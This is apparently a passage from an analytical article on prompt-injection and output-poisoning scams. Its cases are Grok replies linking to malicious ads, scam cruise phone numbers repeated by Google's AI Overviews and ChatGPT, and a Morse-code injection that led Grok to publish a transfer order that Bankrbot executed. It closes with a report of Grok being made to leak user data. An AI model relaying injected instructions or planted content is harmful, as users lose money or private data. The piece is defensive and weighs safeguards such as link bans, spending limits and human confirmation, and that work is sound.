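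*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025), a study of risky links in AI web search, argues that checking only a link's address misses clues in the surrounding content. It proposes a separate AI agent that examines search results and adds warnings or refusals before the user sees them. Such clues existed in the Grok case, where hundreds of accounts were publishing near-identical posts. X could have looked for that pattern without knowing anything about clips.example. Running a second AI agent on every reply would be slower and more expensive, however, and people were sending Grok about a million requests a day.

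### Keeping clickable links out of replies to ads

A simpler rule would bar @grok from posting clickable links under promoted posts. New domains wouldn't help the scammer, because X wouldn't have to judge the address. Grok's replies could still include the advertiser's name and a note that the video's source couldn't be confirmed. X would need to enforce the rule in the software that publishes the replies, because a line in the system prompt would work only as long as the model followed it.

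X wanted people to check ads with Grok, and those checks would be less useful if Grok couldn't link to its evidence. X could make an exception for links to other posts on X, although those posts might contain malicious links.

A scammer could also get around the rule by asking Grok in a reply to an unpaid post and then paying to promote that post, so X would have to remove links from existing replies when a post became an ad. Some people might copy an unclickable address by hand, but presumably far fewer than would click a link.

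OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a general argument that supports this kind of rule. It compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The company caps the refunds because some customers will lie successfully. OpenAI argues that developers should likewise limit what a fooled assistant can do, because filters that sort malicious text from ordinary text usually miss well-developed attacks. In one example, an email disguised as routine staff business fooled ChatGPT in half of the tests.

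OpenAI also separates the "source" through which an attacker influences a system from the "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. On X, the source was the card and the sink was Grok's ability to publish a clickable link. Scanning ads can catch malicious cards, but some will always get through, and they do much less harm if Grok can't publish clickable links.

Of these options, banning links under ads would probably have done the most to stop this scheme for the least effort. The blocklist check would still be useful for Grok's other replies.

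### Advice to users

Make Tech Easier told X users to take extra care with promoted videos that contain adult content, while noting that not all of them are malicious. Cragle advised organisations to teach people that even a "verified" assistant can be fooled.

This is sensible and takes little effort, but users know much less than X does. Someone looking at clips.example can't see the redirects behind the address or the hundreds of other accounts running similar ads. Warnings also have to reach people before they click, and people who read security news are probably not the most likely victims. Even well-informed people get fooled, as happened with a fake cruise hotline in 2025.

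### The cruise hotline

Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in Venice. He searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number and called the one highlighted in the AI Overview, the AI-written answer Google shows with some search results. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), the impostor who answered knew the shuttle's price and pickup points and explained the fees persuasively. Rivlin agreed to pay $768.

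Two bogus charges appeared on his credit card the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed. The article doesn't say whether those charges included the $768, so he may have lost that money.

In such cases, scammers post a phone number they control on review sites, message boards and other pages, claiming it belongs to a company's customer service. Google may repeat the number if it appears often enough. The Washington Post described this as the typical method but didn't trace who had planted the number Rivlin called. OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had cited for the number seemed to have been taken down, which is consistent with that method.

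The newspaper's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, later found that both Google and ChatGPT gave the same scam number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Rivlin had not gotten the number from ChatGPT.

The scam is older than AI Overviews. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of Delta and Coinbase in Google's ordinary results a year earlier. The article also reported that a group of search experts needed about 22 minutes to get a bogus number into a prominent spot. Rivlin's case wasn't the only one involving AI. The Free Press Journal's *Warning* (2025) reported that a 65-year-old lost over $3,000 after calling a number that Google's AI gave for the delivery company Swiggy.

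The usual advice is to get a company's phone number from the company itself. AARP, the American organisation for older people, passes on the US Federal Trade Commission's recommendation to contact an airline through its app. Rivlin had looked for the number in Royal Caribbean's app but couldn't find it, although the company says it's there.

Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, suggested that Google stop showing AI Overviews for searches about business phone numbers. Like the ban on links under ads, this would remove the risky output without judging each number. She and Blumenthal also wanted Google to take the numbers only from its databases of vetted business information. That would work better for hotlines than for Grok's links, because a cruise line has an official number to look up, while no vetted database lists the origin of every video on X. Google said it had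 "taken action" on several of the examples and was working on broader improvements.

### The Bankrbot transfer

In May 2026, someone used one of Grok's public replies to move money. Bankrbot is a trading bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions for people who write to it on X. It creates a wallet for every account that interacts with it, including Grok's.

Grok's wallet had money in it because of a cryptocurrency token that Grok named in March 2025. A user asked for a name, Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankr created the token. Grok's wallet then received part of every DRB trade. It soon earned more than $200,000, and the total had passed $500,000 when ForkLog published *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Bankr's developers made their bot stop responding to Grok, explaining that Grok was not designed to manage a wallet responsibly.

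CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the events of 4 May 2026. An X user posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply that contained a plain-English instruction addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent 3 billion DRB to the wallet named in it. Grok's wallet held a membership token that reportedly widened what it was allowed to transfer. Rivera Campos (2026), in *How Grok got prompt-injected*, says the attacker had sent the token there for that purpose, whereas CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had identified one in the wallet.

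The original message has disappeared, so the account of Grok's part relies on other people's posts. The transfer itself is recorded on a public ledger.

Reports agree on the number of tokens and differ on their value:

| Source | Reported value of 3 billion DRB |
|---|---|
| CryptoSlate | $155,000 to $200,000 |
| Rivera Campos | $150,000 to $174,000 |
| AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* | About $200,000 |
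| OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* | $150,000 to $200,000, and also $155,000 to $180,000 |

These figures imply a price of $0.00005 to $0.000067 per token. The difference is small and easy to explain, because the attacker sold the tokens at once and the price moved sharply. A range of $150,000 to $200,000 is a fair summary of their value at the time, though the attacker may have received less.

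Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the other 20%. That remainder was worth $30,000 to $40,000 at the reported values. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal reward for finding the flaw. Rivera Campos also puts the returned share at about 80%, and adds that the money came back only after DRB holders had identified the attacker.

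The AI Incident Database says more vaguely that linked funds were "later returned or converted". Rankiteo's *LBank, Bankr and Bankrbot*, a weaker source, says the attacker paid the money back in two other cryptocurrencies. Both are compatible with the 80% figure, since someone who had sold the DRB would have had to repay in something else. These accounts don't establish what happened to the rest.

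According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr's bot ignored Grok's replies, but the developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. The block would have stopped the attack, and the developers have since added a stronger one. Owners can also turn off trading through X replies for their accounts. CryptoSlate recommends controls outside the language model, such as spending limits, lists of approved recipients and human confirmation. A spending limit could have reduced the loss even without the block.

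### Who acts on the output

In all three cases, an attacker got a trusted system to repeat something, and someone or something acted on it without checking its source. Grok's link worked only if a person clicked it and, often, followed instructions on the next page. Rivlin talked with the impostor, questioned some of the fees and noticed an unfamiliar company name on the charge. He paid anyway, but he had several chances to stop, and a card payment can be reversed.

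Unlike a reader, Bankrbot could not become suspicious and stop, and nobody could simply cancel the transfer. This case was also the easiest to prevent, because Bankr could limit what its bot would accept and how much it would send, whereas X and Google can't limit what a reader believes. It is also a clearer example of a confused deputy than the Grok links, because the bot had authority over the wallet and the attacker could not have moved the tokens alone.

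Harm can also occur without a click, a call or a payment. In *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, Arntz (2026) reported on 25 August that researchers had got Grok to leak users' personal details and conversation history. The researchers had told xAI in June, but it had not acted by then, and no fix appears to be public as of December 2026.
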